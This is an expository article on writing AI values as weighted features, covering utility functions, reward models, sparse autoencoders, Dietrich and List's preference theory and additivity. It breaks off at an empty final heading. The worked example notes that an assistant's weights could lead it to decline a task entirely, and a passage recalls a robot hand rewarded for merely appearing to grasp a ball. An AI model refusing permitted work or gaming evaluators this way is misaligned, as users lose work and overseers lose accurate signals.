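# Writing an AI system's values as weights on features

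## What it means to write values as weights on features

Researchers use the term "values" for whatever determines how an AI system acts when it has more than one option. One proposal is to write these values as a list of properties that a situation can have, such as "private data exposed", each with a number for how much it counts for or against the situation. Adding up the numbers gives a score, and the system prefers the situation with the higher score. In more ambitious versions, the properties are concepts that the system itself uses to understand its surroundings.

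The idea is older than AI, and anyone who has drawn up a list of pros and cons has used it. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person looking for a flat. A small central flat gets +2 for its location, −1 for its size and −3 for its rent, for a total of −2. A larger flat in the suburbs gets −2, +3 and −1 for the same features, for a total of 0, so the person takes the larger flat.

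### From complete states to features

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, usually represents values with a utility function. This function assigns a number to each complete state of the world, and the number is higher the more the agent wants that state, for whatever reason. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" in a sense that covers both moral commitments and bodily cravings, and that need not track the agent's own pleasure or welfare.

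An agent needs more than a ranking of states to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. *Values*, an introductory page on the theory of agents, illustrates this with a fork in the road. Going left changes nothing, while going right leads either to something better or to something worse. The agent can't determine whether the gamble is worth taking from the order of the three outcomes alone. If each outcome has a numerical utility, the agent can multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, add the products for each action to get its expected utility, and compare the two actions.

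This works in theory, but no real agent could store such a function as a table. If a state of the world consisted only of yes-or-no facts, ten facts would give 1,024 possible states, and three hundred would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue more generally in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, so it is smaller than that world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. It would be even less able to hold a table with an entry for every way the world might have been.

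A short rule such as "count the paperclips" can assign numbers to any quantity of states without a table. But it still needs a complete state as its input, and the agent never has one. Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that if a state is a description of quarks, and the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the rule must also be able to detect these from quarks. Demski would rather drop complete worlds and attach values directly to events that the agent can think about, treating tables and chairs as no less basic than quarks. A reviewer of the essay agrees that the problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't settle what language the agent uses for its propositions or how it revises their values as it learns.

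The weighted-feature format is one answer to the question about language. It scores a situation x as

V(x) = w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + … + wₙ·fₙ(x)

Each f is a feature, a property that the situation has (1), lacks (0) or has to some degree. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. Ten yes-or-no features combine into 1,024 cases, but the agent stores only ten weights instead of a value for each case. This works only if the ten contributions simply add up.

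Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a formal version of this idea. They start from a finite set of features, a function that gives the strength of each feature in each possible course of events, and a "reward object" that records how much a person likes each feature. The value of a course of events is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. They also show that if every possible step from one state to the next is treated as a separate feature, the formula becomes the ordinary scoring rule of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. Without a limit on what may be a feature, the format rules out nothing, because one could take the whole utility function as a single feature and give it a weight of 1.

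### A worked example

Take an assistant that weighs three features of a plan for handling a user's request.

| Feature | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request met | +3 | 1 (fully) | 0.6 |
| Private data exposed | −5 | 1 (yes) | 0 (no) |
| Hours spent | −0.5 each | 2 | 4 |
| **Score** | | **−3** | **−0.2** |

Plan A scores 3 − 5 − 1 = −3. Plan B scores 1.8 − 0 − 2 = −0.2, so the assistant chooses B, the slower plan that does only part of the job.

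The weights work as exchange rates. One exposure lowers a plan's score as much as ten hours do, and fully meeting a request offsets six hours. Multiplying all three weights by ten would change no decision, so −5 means nothing on its own. The sum can also account for risk if a probability replaces a yes or no. If plan A carried only a 10% chance of exposure, its expected score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the assistant would choose it. The two plans tie when the chance is 44%.

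Weights can also have consequences that their designer did not foresee. Doing nothing meets no request, exposes no data and takes no time, so it scores 0, a higher score than either plan. An assistant with these weights will therefore decline the task if it can. The designer would have to raise the weight on "request met" above about 3.33 for the assistant to choose plan B.

### Specifying values and describing them

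A designer who writes down the −5 before building the assistant is specifying values that the system should have. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a procedure for this and illustrate it with route planning. The designer lists wishes such as avoiding traffic, avoiding tolls and driving safely, and asks of each why it matters, until the list comes down to basics like saving time and money. Measurable quantities, such as the length of the trip in seconds, then stand in for the basics. Finally a person compares pairs of hypothetical trips, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. How much a single answer rules out is easy to see with the assistant. A person who prefers plan B to plan A has told the designer only that

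0.4·w(met) + w(exposed) − 2·w(hour) < 0

With the other two weights unchanged, any weight below −2.2 satisfies this, including −5 and −3. Narrowing the range takes more comparisons.

To describe the values of an assistant that already exists, an observer looks for the weights that best account for what it does. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, represents an agent's value system as weights on named values. The weights are correct if the resulting scores rank courses of events as the agent ranks them.

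The arithmetic is the same whether the weights specify the values a system should have or describe the values it does have, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A specification is wrong if it omits something people care about, even if the system follows it exactly, whereas a description is wrong if it doesn't match how the system behaves, however admirable the weights look. Writing a weight of −5 in a design document does not guarantee that the finished system will have anything like that weight.

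### Whose concepts the features are

Trip length and private data are human concepts, but features can also come from the system's own concepts, which make up the ontology of its world model. A world model is the internal model that an agent uses to represent and predict its surroundings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, requires only that it capture some aspects of an environment in a way that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Its ontology is the set of concepts it contains. For example, a weather model's ontology includes pressure and humidity but not picnics.

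There is some reason to think that capable systems must have world models, even if nobody designed them to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent can reach a wide range of multi-step goals, its choices reveal an estimate of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. The proof repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals, either of which will do, and infers the probabilities from the agent's tendency to pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also showed that no such estimate is possible for agents that optimise only the next outcome. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part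 of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though random behaviour yields a poorer estimate. Both results support the claim that such agents have predictive knowledge, but neither shows which concepts they use to represent it, or whether any part of it corresponds to "private data".

This matters because a system can act only on what its world model represents. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes a system that models its world, rates the outcomes it could bring about, and takes the action with the best-rated outcome. It rates outcomes as its model describes them, so people have to identify whatever they want it to value within that model. Suppose the assistant's ontology contains files, recipients and permissions but nothing that amounts to privacy. The −5 then applies to nothing, or it applies to a stand-in, such as strings of digits that look like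 telephone numbers. Features from the system's own ontology avoid this problem because the system already represents them.

The same applies to people. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what a person can value depends on the concepts the person is using at the time. A system may also represent things that its overseers cannot judge. Lang and Forré give the example of whether an attempted proof is correct, which a person may care about but be unable to check. The drawback of using a system's own concepts is that they may not match anyone else's and may change as it learns.

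### Reward functions, reward models and sparse autoencoders

Most of the experimental evidence on the format comes from three tools. The simplest is the reward function, a rule that gives situations or actions a numerical score, which a learning system is trained to maximise. Designers often write it by hand as a weighted sum. Zhu notes that a robot's reward function might include task success, time taken, energy used and safety.

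For a chatbot nobody knows how to write such a rule, so developers train one. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two outputs they prefer, and its score then serves as the reward function. The standard recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, assumes that each output i has a hidden score rᵢ and that a judge prefers i to j with probability

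P(i preferred to j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If the assistant's plan B had a hidden score of −0.2 and its other plan had −3, a judge would pick plan B about 94% of the time. This probability depends only on the gap of 2.8. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level. Comparisons also reveal only what the judges believed they saw. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

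Developers usually make a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with a small component that outputs one number. That component is typically a weighted sum over the network's internal activity, so a reward model already has the form of V(x). People can rarely interpret the individual quantities in the sum, but they can still test whether a given concept pushes the score up. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such tests, finds the direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a concept and measures how closely it aligns with the final weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. For the concept of agreement, the alignment was 0.34 in the reward model Skywork and 0.07 in another, ArmoRM.

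Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find better quantities to put in the sum. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on the internal activity of another network. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it turns the activity at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training reduces the rebuilding error while keeping nearly all the numbers at zero for any one input. Researchers hope each number will stand for something recognisable, and they check by looking at the text that makes it largest or by artificially increasing it to see what changes.

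*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) attaches reward weights to features of this kind. Feature 36785, labeled "guidance and support", has a weight of +0.00036. The sample texts that activate it include an offer of further help, which fits the label, and a friendly goodbye, which fits less well. The weight applies to the pattern of activity, regardless of the label. How far such features can be trusted is disputed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design assumptions, goals and experimental settings make it hard to judge how well the method works.

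### Two questions for the format

A weighted sum can express a system's values only if its preferences are separable, meaning that the ranking of options that differ in some features does not depend on the features they share. In the assistant's case, the score falls by five points for exposing private data, even if the user asked it to publish the data. A sum of separate contributions cannot make that penalty depend on consent unless somebody redefines the feature as "private data exposed without consent".

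It is also unclear whether anyone can find the right features and keep track of them as the system learns. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a system's ontology corresponds to the thing people want it to value. Until someone solves this problem for "private data exposed", the weight of −5 can't be attached to a feature.

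## Preferences built from salient properties and basic desires

A weighted sum needs a list of features to weight, and standard decision theory offers little help in drawing one up because it takes an agent's preferences as given and works out how the agent should act on them. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) propose a theory of how preferences form. In their theory, an agent's preferences depend on which features of the options the agent takes into account, and these features can change from one situation to the next.

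### From features to preferences

The theory begins with a set of mutually exclusive alternatives that together cover all the relevant possibilities. They may be possible worlds, policies or cakes. An agent forming a preference considers only some of the alternatives' features, which Dietrich and List call "properties". One car buyer may look at price, safety and emissions, while another cares only about whether the car will impress the neighbours. The properties an agent considers are the salient ones, and the set of them, M, is the agent's motivational state. M can change while the alternatives stay the same. For example, after having gallstones, a person may start to judge food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

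What makes a feature salient is a question for psychology. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, sketch three possible answers without choosing between them. The agent may only need to be able to distinguish alternatives that have the feature from those that lack it. The agent may also need to understand what the feature is like. For example, a policy maker may know that an invasion means war but remain unmoved because they have no real sense of what war involves. Or the agent may need to be paying attention to the feature.

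The remaining ingredient is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of features. It connects M to the agent's preferences by a single rule:

In state M, the agent likes x at least as much as y if and only if the weighing relation ranks the set of features in M that x has at least as high as the set of features in M that y has.

If the same weighing relation yields the agent's preferences in every possible state, those preferences form a property-based family. The agent may rank the alternatives differently in each state, but the ranking of combinations of properties stays the same. The theory allows this ranking to consist of judgements about which combinations are better, or merely of dispositions to prefer some to others.

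### Four rankings of the same cakes

Dietrich and List illustrate the rule with four cakes, each either sweet or plain and either healthy or unhealthy. Only sweetness and health can become salient, so there are four possible states.

| Salient features | The agent's ranking |
|---|---|
| Sweet, healthy | sweet healthy > plain healthy > sweet unhealthy > plain unhealthy |
| Sweet | sweet healthy = sweet unhealthy > plain healthy = plain unhealthy |
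| Healthy | sweet healthy = plain healthy > sweet unhealthy = plain unhealthy |
| None | all four equal |

When both features are salient, the plain healthy cake beats the sweet unhealthy one. When only sweetness is salient, these two cakes change places, because the plain one now has no feature that counts. When nothing is salient, the agent has no grounds for preferring any cake to any other. One weighing relation produces all four rows:

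{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

If "healthy" has a weight of 2 and "sweet" has a weight of 1, the highest-ranked option is both healthy and sweet, with a score of 3, followed by one that is only healthy (2), one that is only sweet (1), and one that is neither (0).

A feature can therefore fail to affect a choice either because it has no weight or because it isn't salient. Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a player ranks outcomes by the sum of the salient amounts. If only the player's own money is salient, defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, so the player defects. If both players' money is salient, cooperating gives a total of 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator,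 and 3 instead of 2 against a defector, so the player cooperates. The weighing relation is the same in both cases. An observer who fitted weights to the selfish choices would give the other player's money a weight of zero, and would wrongly predict defection once that money became salient.

The theory can also specify what an agent ought to prefer, if we replace the features that matter to the agent with those that should. The agent may then fall short by considering the wrong features or by weighing the right ones badly. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) represents a very large class of moral theories with the same two parameters, the relevant features and the weighing relation. Two theories can share a weighing relation and differ only in which features are relevant. For example, both may rank a better position above a worse one, but only the worst-off person's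 position is relevant in one theory and only the best-off person's in the other.

### What the axioms guarantee

Dietrich and List derive property-based preferences from two simpler conditions:

1. The agent is indifferent between alternatives that have the same salient features.
2. If more features become salient, and neither x nor y has any of them, the agent's preference between x and y does not change.

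Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to the second axiom. A diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. When "Bordeaux is served at dinner" becomes salient, the diner takes a more sophisticated attitude to food and comes to prefer the organic restaurant, although neither place serves wine. They reply that "the food is sophisticated" must also have become salient, and the organic restaurant has that feature. This saves the axiom, but a defender could save it from almost any counterexample by adding a salient feature after the fact.

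The first theorem shows that preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when they are property-based, provided that the features shared by any two possible motivational states also form a possible motivational state. Without this condition, preferences can satisfy both axioms without being property-based. For example, suppose a person sometimes considers sweetness and health, and sometimes sweetness and price, but never sweetness alone. In the first state, this person could prefer a cake whose only salient feature is sweetness to a cake with no salient features, and in the second state do the reverse. Both axioms allow this, but no weighing relation can rank {sweet} both above and below { }. If sweetness alone is a possible state, the axioms require the preference between these two cakes to be the same in both larger states as it is in that one.

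The second theorem replaces axiom 2 with a stronger one, which says that a newly salient feature doesn't change the preference between x and y if both have it or both lack it. The theorem also requires that every subset of a possible state be a possible state. Preferences then satisfy the axioms exactly when some separable weighing relation represents them, meaning one in which features shared by two options never affect their ranking. Separability is also the central condition in Gérard Debreu's theorem on when values add up. Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker axiom, because they don't want to rule out in advance that one feature's effect depends on another.

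The agent's preferences determine a unique weighing relation only for pairs of combinations that the agent can compare in the same state. In the cake example, the agent can compare all four combinations when both features are salient, so its preferences determine the full ranking. If sweetness and health could never be salient together, we could infer from the agent's preferences that {sweet} and {healthy} each rank above { }, but not which of the two ranks higher.

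Even a full ranking of the cakes doesn't determine the weights. Weights of 100 on healthy and 1 on sweet give the same order as weights of 2 and 1, and only preferences over gambles can distinguish them. Suppose the agent can have the plain healthy cake for certain, or a fifty-fifty chance of the sweet healthy cake or the sweet unhealthy one. With weights of 2 and 1, both options score 2. With 100 and 1, the certain cake scores 100 and the gamble 51. Dietrich and List extend their axioms to gambles and prove that preferences over them determine the value of each relevant combination of features, apart from the choice of zero and unit. This result requires every consistent combination of possible features to have an alternative with exactly those features.

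### Rankings that no weights can produce

Some weighing relations do not correspond to any set of weights. Imagine someone who likes sweet cakes and healthy cakes but suspects any cake that is both of containing artificial sweetener:

{healthy} > {sweet} > {sweet, healthy} > { }

Since {sweet} beats { }, sweetness would need a positive weight. But then {sweet, healthy} would have to beat {healthy}, and it doesn't. These preferences satisfy axiom 2 but violate the stronger axiom. When only sweetness is salient, this person prefers the sweet healthy cake to the unsweet healthy one, but the preference reverses when health also becomes salient, even though both cakes are healthy.

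A weighing relation can treat consent in the same way. It can rank "private data exposed" below the empty set of features, and rank "private data exposed, user consented" no lower than "user consented" alone. But "private data exposed" then no longer counts for or against a plan by itself. Dietrich and List point out that we can say unambiguously which way a feature counts only if the relation is separable.

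The weighing relation can also be lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The agent compares two options on the most important feature and looks at the next one only to break a tie. For three yes-or-no features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same ranking, because each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones. But the rankings can differ when outcomes are uncertain. A 30% chance of the top feature has an expected score of 1.2, less than the 2 points for having the second feature for certain, whereas an agent who gives the top feature absolute priority would take the chance.

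The weighing relation can even contain a cycle when the agent's preferences in each state form a consistent ranking. Dietrich and List describe a market with three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. An agent can rank {fast} above {big}, {big} above {friendly} and {friendly} above {fast}, because no single state involves all three comparisons. No weights could reproduce these rankings, because each weight would have to be larger than the next, and the last larger than the first. If the market also had a car for every other combination of features, including one that was only fast, the agent would have to rank them all when all three features were salient, which would rule out the cycle.

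### The agent's alternatives and the modeller's

Dietrich and List also offer a "double-ontology" reading, on which the alternatives change between contexts instead of the agent's preferences. They distinguish the modeller's alternatives, here the four cakes, from the alternatives as the agent perceives them. In each context, a perception function maps each of the modeller's alternatives to the combination of salient features that the agent sees in it. When only sweetness is salient, the agent perceives just two kinds of cake, sweet and not sweet. On this reading, the weighing relation is a stable preference ranking over perceived alternatives. The mathematics is the same on both readings, and Dietrich and List suggest that choosing between them may be a question for psychology.

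The difference matters to anyone describing another mind, because observers start with their own list of options. Someone who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will make the same choices as someone who can tell them apart but enjoys them equally, since both are indifferent between the two. If the first person learns the difference, they may come to prefer one drink without any change in what they value, whereas the second person already knows the difference.

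Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, object to defining the options from the start as the agent perceives them, because the modeller doesn't know the agent's perceptions in advance and can at most infer them after watching the agent choose. A description of an agent's values therefore contains two hypotheses, one about how the agent perceives the options and one about how it ranks them as perceived, and the agent's choices test both at once.

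### Features of the context

The 2016 theory also lets an option's features depend on the context in which it is offered. A yoghurt is low-fat in any shop, but whether it is the cheapest on display depends on the other yoghurts, and whether music is playing depends only on the shop. The context can affect choice by supplying some of the features the agent cares about, or by changing which features are salient.

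Dietrich and List illustrate this with four dinner guests choosing fruit from a basket, where taking the last fruit of its kind is impolite. Pauline and William both put politeness before size, but William forgets about politeness when he smells chocolate.

| Guest | Salient features | Two small apples and a big banana | The same plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Banana | Banana |
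| Pauline | Size, politeness | An apple | An apple |
| Coco | None without chocolate, size with it | Any fruit | Banana |
| William | Size, politeness; only size with chocolate | An apple | Banana |

Pauline's choices would seem inconsistent to an observer who recorded only the type and size of each fruit, because she takes a big banana when there are two but refuses it when there is only one. Her choices are consistent if the observer also records whether taking each fruit is polite.

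Several explanations can fit the same choices. Dietrich and List prove that any explanation in which salience varies has an equivalent in which it doesn't. For example, Coco could always notice both size and chocolate, but care about size only when chocolate is present. This explanation fixes the list of features but not the weight on size, whereas the original uses ordinary weights that switch on and off with salience. The observed choices don't favour either explanation, though the two may lead to different predictions about contexts that nobody has observed yet.

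The modeller must also limit which features an explanation can use. If "being this banana in this basket" is allowed, the theory can fit any choices, just as a weighted sum can if the whole utility function is allowed as a feature.

### Red cups and umbrellas

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, likes the general approach but doubts that salient features are the agent's reasons. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups while the tea comes in blue ones. A model in which "red cup" is the only salient feature predicts your choice as well as one in which taste is salient.

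To choose between explanations, Dietrich and List favour features that make an observable difference to choice, short and stable lists of salient features, and explanations that fit other evidence, such as what people say about their choices. If coffee has always come in red cups, past choices cannot show whether its taste or the cup's colour explains them. An experimenter could rule out the red-cup hypothesis by serving the coffee in a blue cup and seeing what you do, but this requires new choices.

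Schwarz suggests that the theory could define a salient feature as one that is a reason for the agent's preference. This excludes features that a person attends to without caring about them, such as the colour of a cup. But the definition takes reasons for granted, so the theory can no longer explain what a reason is. It also leaves the role of attention unclear, since attending to a feature is not enough to make it salient.

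Many of the reasons people give are not features of this kind. You might say you are carrying an umbrella because it is raining, but it is raining whether or not you carry one. With the umbrella, you are dry and warm but have a slightly uncomfortable arm. Without it, your hands are free but you are wet and cold. The first outcome is better because you are dry and warm. Unless you love or hate rain for its own sake, it matters only because it links the umbrella to something you value, so it does not belong on the list of features. Schwarz concludes that "reason" covers both what ultimately matters and whatever suggests that an option will promote it, and that Dietrich and List model only the former.

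Sher's *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (2018) offers a way to weigh facts such as the fact that it is raining. As Schwarz explains it, the weight of a fact in favour of one act over another is the amount by which learning it raises the expected advantage of that act. Suppose that being dry and warm is worth 5 and carrying an umbrella is worth −1. Taking the umbrella is then 4 points better than leaving it if it rains and 1 point worse if it doesn't. At a 30% chance of rain, its expected advantage is 0.5. Learning that it is raining raises this to 4, so the rain has a weight of 3.5. If you were already 90% sure of rain, the same fact would have a weight of only 0.5, even though you valued being dry just as much. A list of your values compiled from the reasons you give would therefore mix weights that depend on your beliefs with weights that don't.

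### Basic desires and averages

The account in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* keeps these apart by starting from basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Wanting a headache to stop is usually basic. Wanting a hammer is not, because it comes from wanting to hang a picture and believing that a hammer will help. Take an agent with just two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired. Four possibilities then settle everything the agent ultimately cares about, and the textbook gives them these values:

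| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| **No pain** | 5 | 0 |
| **Pain** | 1 | −5 |

These values don't depend on what the agent believes. They are not a weighted sum either, since pain lowers the value by four points with admiration and by five without it. Basic desires fix the value of each complete possibility, whether or not that value is a sum.

The desirability of a less specific proposition, such as "I will be in pain", does depend on belief. It is an average over the complete possibilities in which the proposition is true, by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discovered in the 1960s:

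U(A) = U(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) × P(Sₙ given A)

Here U is desirability, P is the agent's degree of belief, and exactly one of S₁ to Sₙ is true. Suppose the agent expects to be admired with 90% probability if in pain and 5% if not. The desirability of pain is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and that of freedom from pain is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The agent would therefore rather learn that pain is coming, even though pain makes things worse whether or not the agent is admired.

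Averaging also offers a rival explanation of why preferences change. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. The person's basic desires may have stayed the same, with each piece of news changing only the probabilities. Dietrich and List accept that some changes work like this but deny that all do. A person fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because they predict that the wine would tempt them once they were inside, even if they learned nothing new about it. People's preferences also switch back and forth as their surroundings change, whereas learning only rules possibilities out. Every switch could count as new information if the possibilities were described in enough detail, but the agent would then need beliefs and preferences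 about an enormous number of them. That seems a fair objection to using beliefs to explain every change, though it doesn't undermine the distinction between basic and derived desires.

The same distinction separates the weight of a feature from the desirability of learning that it is present. The flat-hunting example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a flat of 200 square metres. Suppose that this size counts +5, a central location +2, a suburban one −2, a monthly rent of £1,000 −6 and a rent of £100 0. A central flat of this size for £100 would score 7, and a suburban one for £1,000 would score −3. If you learned only that you would be renting a flat of this size, you would sensibly give about 95% probability to the expensive suburban one and the rest to the cheap central one. The desirability of the news is then 0.95 × (−3) + 0.05 × 7 = −2.5.

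The size is still as attractive as ever, but the news is bad because of what it suggests about location and rent. If someone asked how pleased you would be to end up in such a flat, your answer would be near −2.5. To recover the +5, they would have to ask you to compare flats that differ only in size.

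## When adding up weights is enough, and when it fails

Comparing flats that differ only in size shows how much size counts, provided the answer doesn't depend on which flats you compare. If an extra room is worth five points in the centre but only one in the suburbs, size has no single weight. Separability is the condition that rules out such dependence, and it has a weak form and a strong form.

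### Weak and strong separability

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* represents each option as a list of attributes, such as ⟨40 m², central, £500⟩ for a flat. A yes-or-no feature is an attribute with two possible values. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two lists that differ in just one position never depends on what is in the other positions. Most people's preferences about rent meet this condition, since they would rather pay £400 than £500 for a flat of any given size and location. The preferences of someone who wants four friends to be equally happy violate it. For that person, raising one friend's pleasure from 2 to 8 makes things worse if the other three are at 2, and better if they are at 8.

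Strong separability extends the condition to lists that differ in several positions at once. Suppose that at £500 a month you prefer a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m², but at £400 you prefer the beach flat. These choices violate strong separability, because both flats have the same rent in each comparison, yet changing it reverses your preference. They are consistent with weak separability, which only covers flats that differ in a single feature, because these two differ in both size and location.

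The assistant fails even the weak test if its aversion to exposing private data depends on the user's consent.

### Debreu's theorem

If scores add up, the features that two options share contribute the same amount to both and cancel out. An additive ranking must therefore be strongly separable. The converse is harder to show. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, set out the proof, which appeared in print in 1960. In essence, the theorem is this:

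Suppose preferences are complete and transitive, at least three attributes matter, and certain technical conditions hold. Then the preferences have an additive representation exactly when they are strongly separable.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if preferring x to y and y to z implies preferring x to z. An additive representation assigns a number, called a subvalue, to each value of each attribute, so that the sums of the options' subvalues rank the options as the agent does.

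With only two attributes, strong separability is equivalent to weak separability, so the theorem needs a stronger condition called double cancellation. Suppose you like a 40 m² flat in the centre at least as much as a 50 m² flat in the suburbs, and a 50 m² flat at the beach at least as much as a 60 m² flat in the centre. Moving from the suburbs to the centre makes up for losing 10 m², and moving from the centre to the beach makes up for losing another 10 m². Double cancellation then requires you to like a 40 m² flat at the beach at least as much as a 60 m² flat in the suburbs.

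The textbook skips the technical conditions, but they matter for yes-or-no features. Debreu's version of the theorem covers attributes that vary continuously, such as size and rent. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that with a finite number of options, a strongly separable ranking may have no weights that reproduce it. One such ranking can be built from five features, A to E, with weights of 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20. It orders combinations by their totals and breaks ties as follows, including when both options also share other features.

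| Tied total | Preferred combination | Other combination |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | A, C | D |
| 12 | A, D | B, C |
| 21 | C, D | A, E |
| 22 | B, E | A, C, D |

This ranking is complete, transitive and strongly separable, but no set of weights can represent it. If one did, the preferred combination in each row would have the higher total, so the four preferred combinations would together total more than the other four. But both columns contain A, C and D twice and B and E once, so their totals must be equal. The error is small here, since the original weights get everything right except the ties.

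When attributes are fine-grained and small changes in them make small differences to overall value, the additive utility function is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero. The ranking of the four cakes left the weights on sweetness and health open, but a ranking of many flats can fix the exchange rates by showing how much extra space, or how large a cut in rent, makes up for a longer journey. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests this as an answer to the ordinalists, economists who held that utilities mean nothing beyond the order they represent.

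Additivity also lets an agent with ten yes-or-no basic desires store ten weights instead of 1,024 values. The agent needs twenty numbers if the absence of each desired thing gets its own number instead of counting as zero.

### Additive values need not be linear

A value is linear in a quantity if each extra unit counts the same. The assistant that loses half a point for every hour it spends has values linear in time. Additive values don't have to be linear. In a comment on Schwarz's *Is value additive?*, a reader objects that people get less from each additional unit of a good, which is why economists often use the logarithm of a quantity. Schwarz replies that the subvalue can be the logarithm. If every doubling of your income adds one point, an extra £10,000 counts for less as you get richer, but it can still count the same whether you are healthy or ill. Additivity would fail only if the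 value of income depended on your health or another feature.

A sum can rank options correctly even when their value is a product of their features. Suppose the value of a concert is the quality of the music times the quality of the company, each rated from 1 to 4. Adding the logarithms of the two ratings ranks concerts in the same order as multiplying the ratings.

Multiplying ratings and adding their logarithms rank certain outcomes in the same order, but they can rank options differently when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose an agent must choose between a concert rated 2 for both music and company and a gamble with an equal chance of a concert rated 1 for both or one rated 4 for both. If the agent multiplies the ratings, the certain concert scores 4 and the gamble averages 8.5, so it prefers the gamble. If it adds base-2 logarithms, the certain concert scores 2 and the gamble averages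 2, so it is indifferent.

### Wholes that are not the sum of their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, a painting may be good because its two halves contrast, though neither half has that contrast on its own.

Jonathan Dancy, a more recent philosopher, rejects the assumption that a part has the same value in every whole. He applies the same idea, known as holism, to reasons. A promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but it may be no reason at all if someone forced you to make it. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) argues that at least one of the two assumptions must be false, because together they lead to an absurd atomism. It sides with Moore, partly because letting a part's value vary introduces more values than necessary.

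*A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) gives an example in which helping Bert alone and helping Ernie alone each have a weight of 10, but helping both has a weight of only 18. Two fixed weights can't produce all three numbers without a further term. On a view like Moore's, each benefit keeps its weight of 10 and the combination takes away 2, while on a view like Dancy's, each benefit has a weight of 9 when the other is present. Both views give the same total, so no choice that depends only on these totals can tell them apart.

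Another standard example comes from Kant, who supposedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one. If so, both the weight on happiness and its sign depend on the person's character.

A writer on an online forum complains more generally that philosophers usually split value up by person, moment, possible future or kind of value, and then add up the pieces. The writer traces many paradoxes about human values to this step. A commenter adds that good experiences are often fragile, as when terrible lyrics spoil a song or one persistent guest spoils a party.

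Another commenter replies that theorems support two of these sums, the one over possible futures and the one over people. The theorem for the sum over people is John Harsanyi's, from 1955. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains it with a choice between giving everyone 10 units of utility and giving half the people 20 and the other half nothing. When a coin toss decides which half gets 20, each person expects 10 and, if they care only about expected utility, is indifferent between the toss and a certain 10. Harsanyi assumes that society should be indifferent when everyone is, and that society also ranks gambles by expected utility. The two unequal outcomes seem equally good, so each must be as good as the coin toss, and therefore as good as giving everyone 10.

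Many people will find that conclusion wrong, but Harsanyi's argument shows that they have to reject one of its assumptions and can't simply object to adding. Sums over moments or kinds of value assume separability, meaning that each part contributes independently of the others, and this is easier to doubt. For example, someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, but not wine every day, values today's glass less if they had one yesterday.

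### Keeling's dilemma

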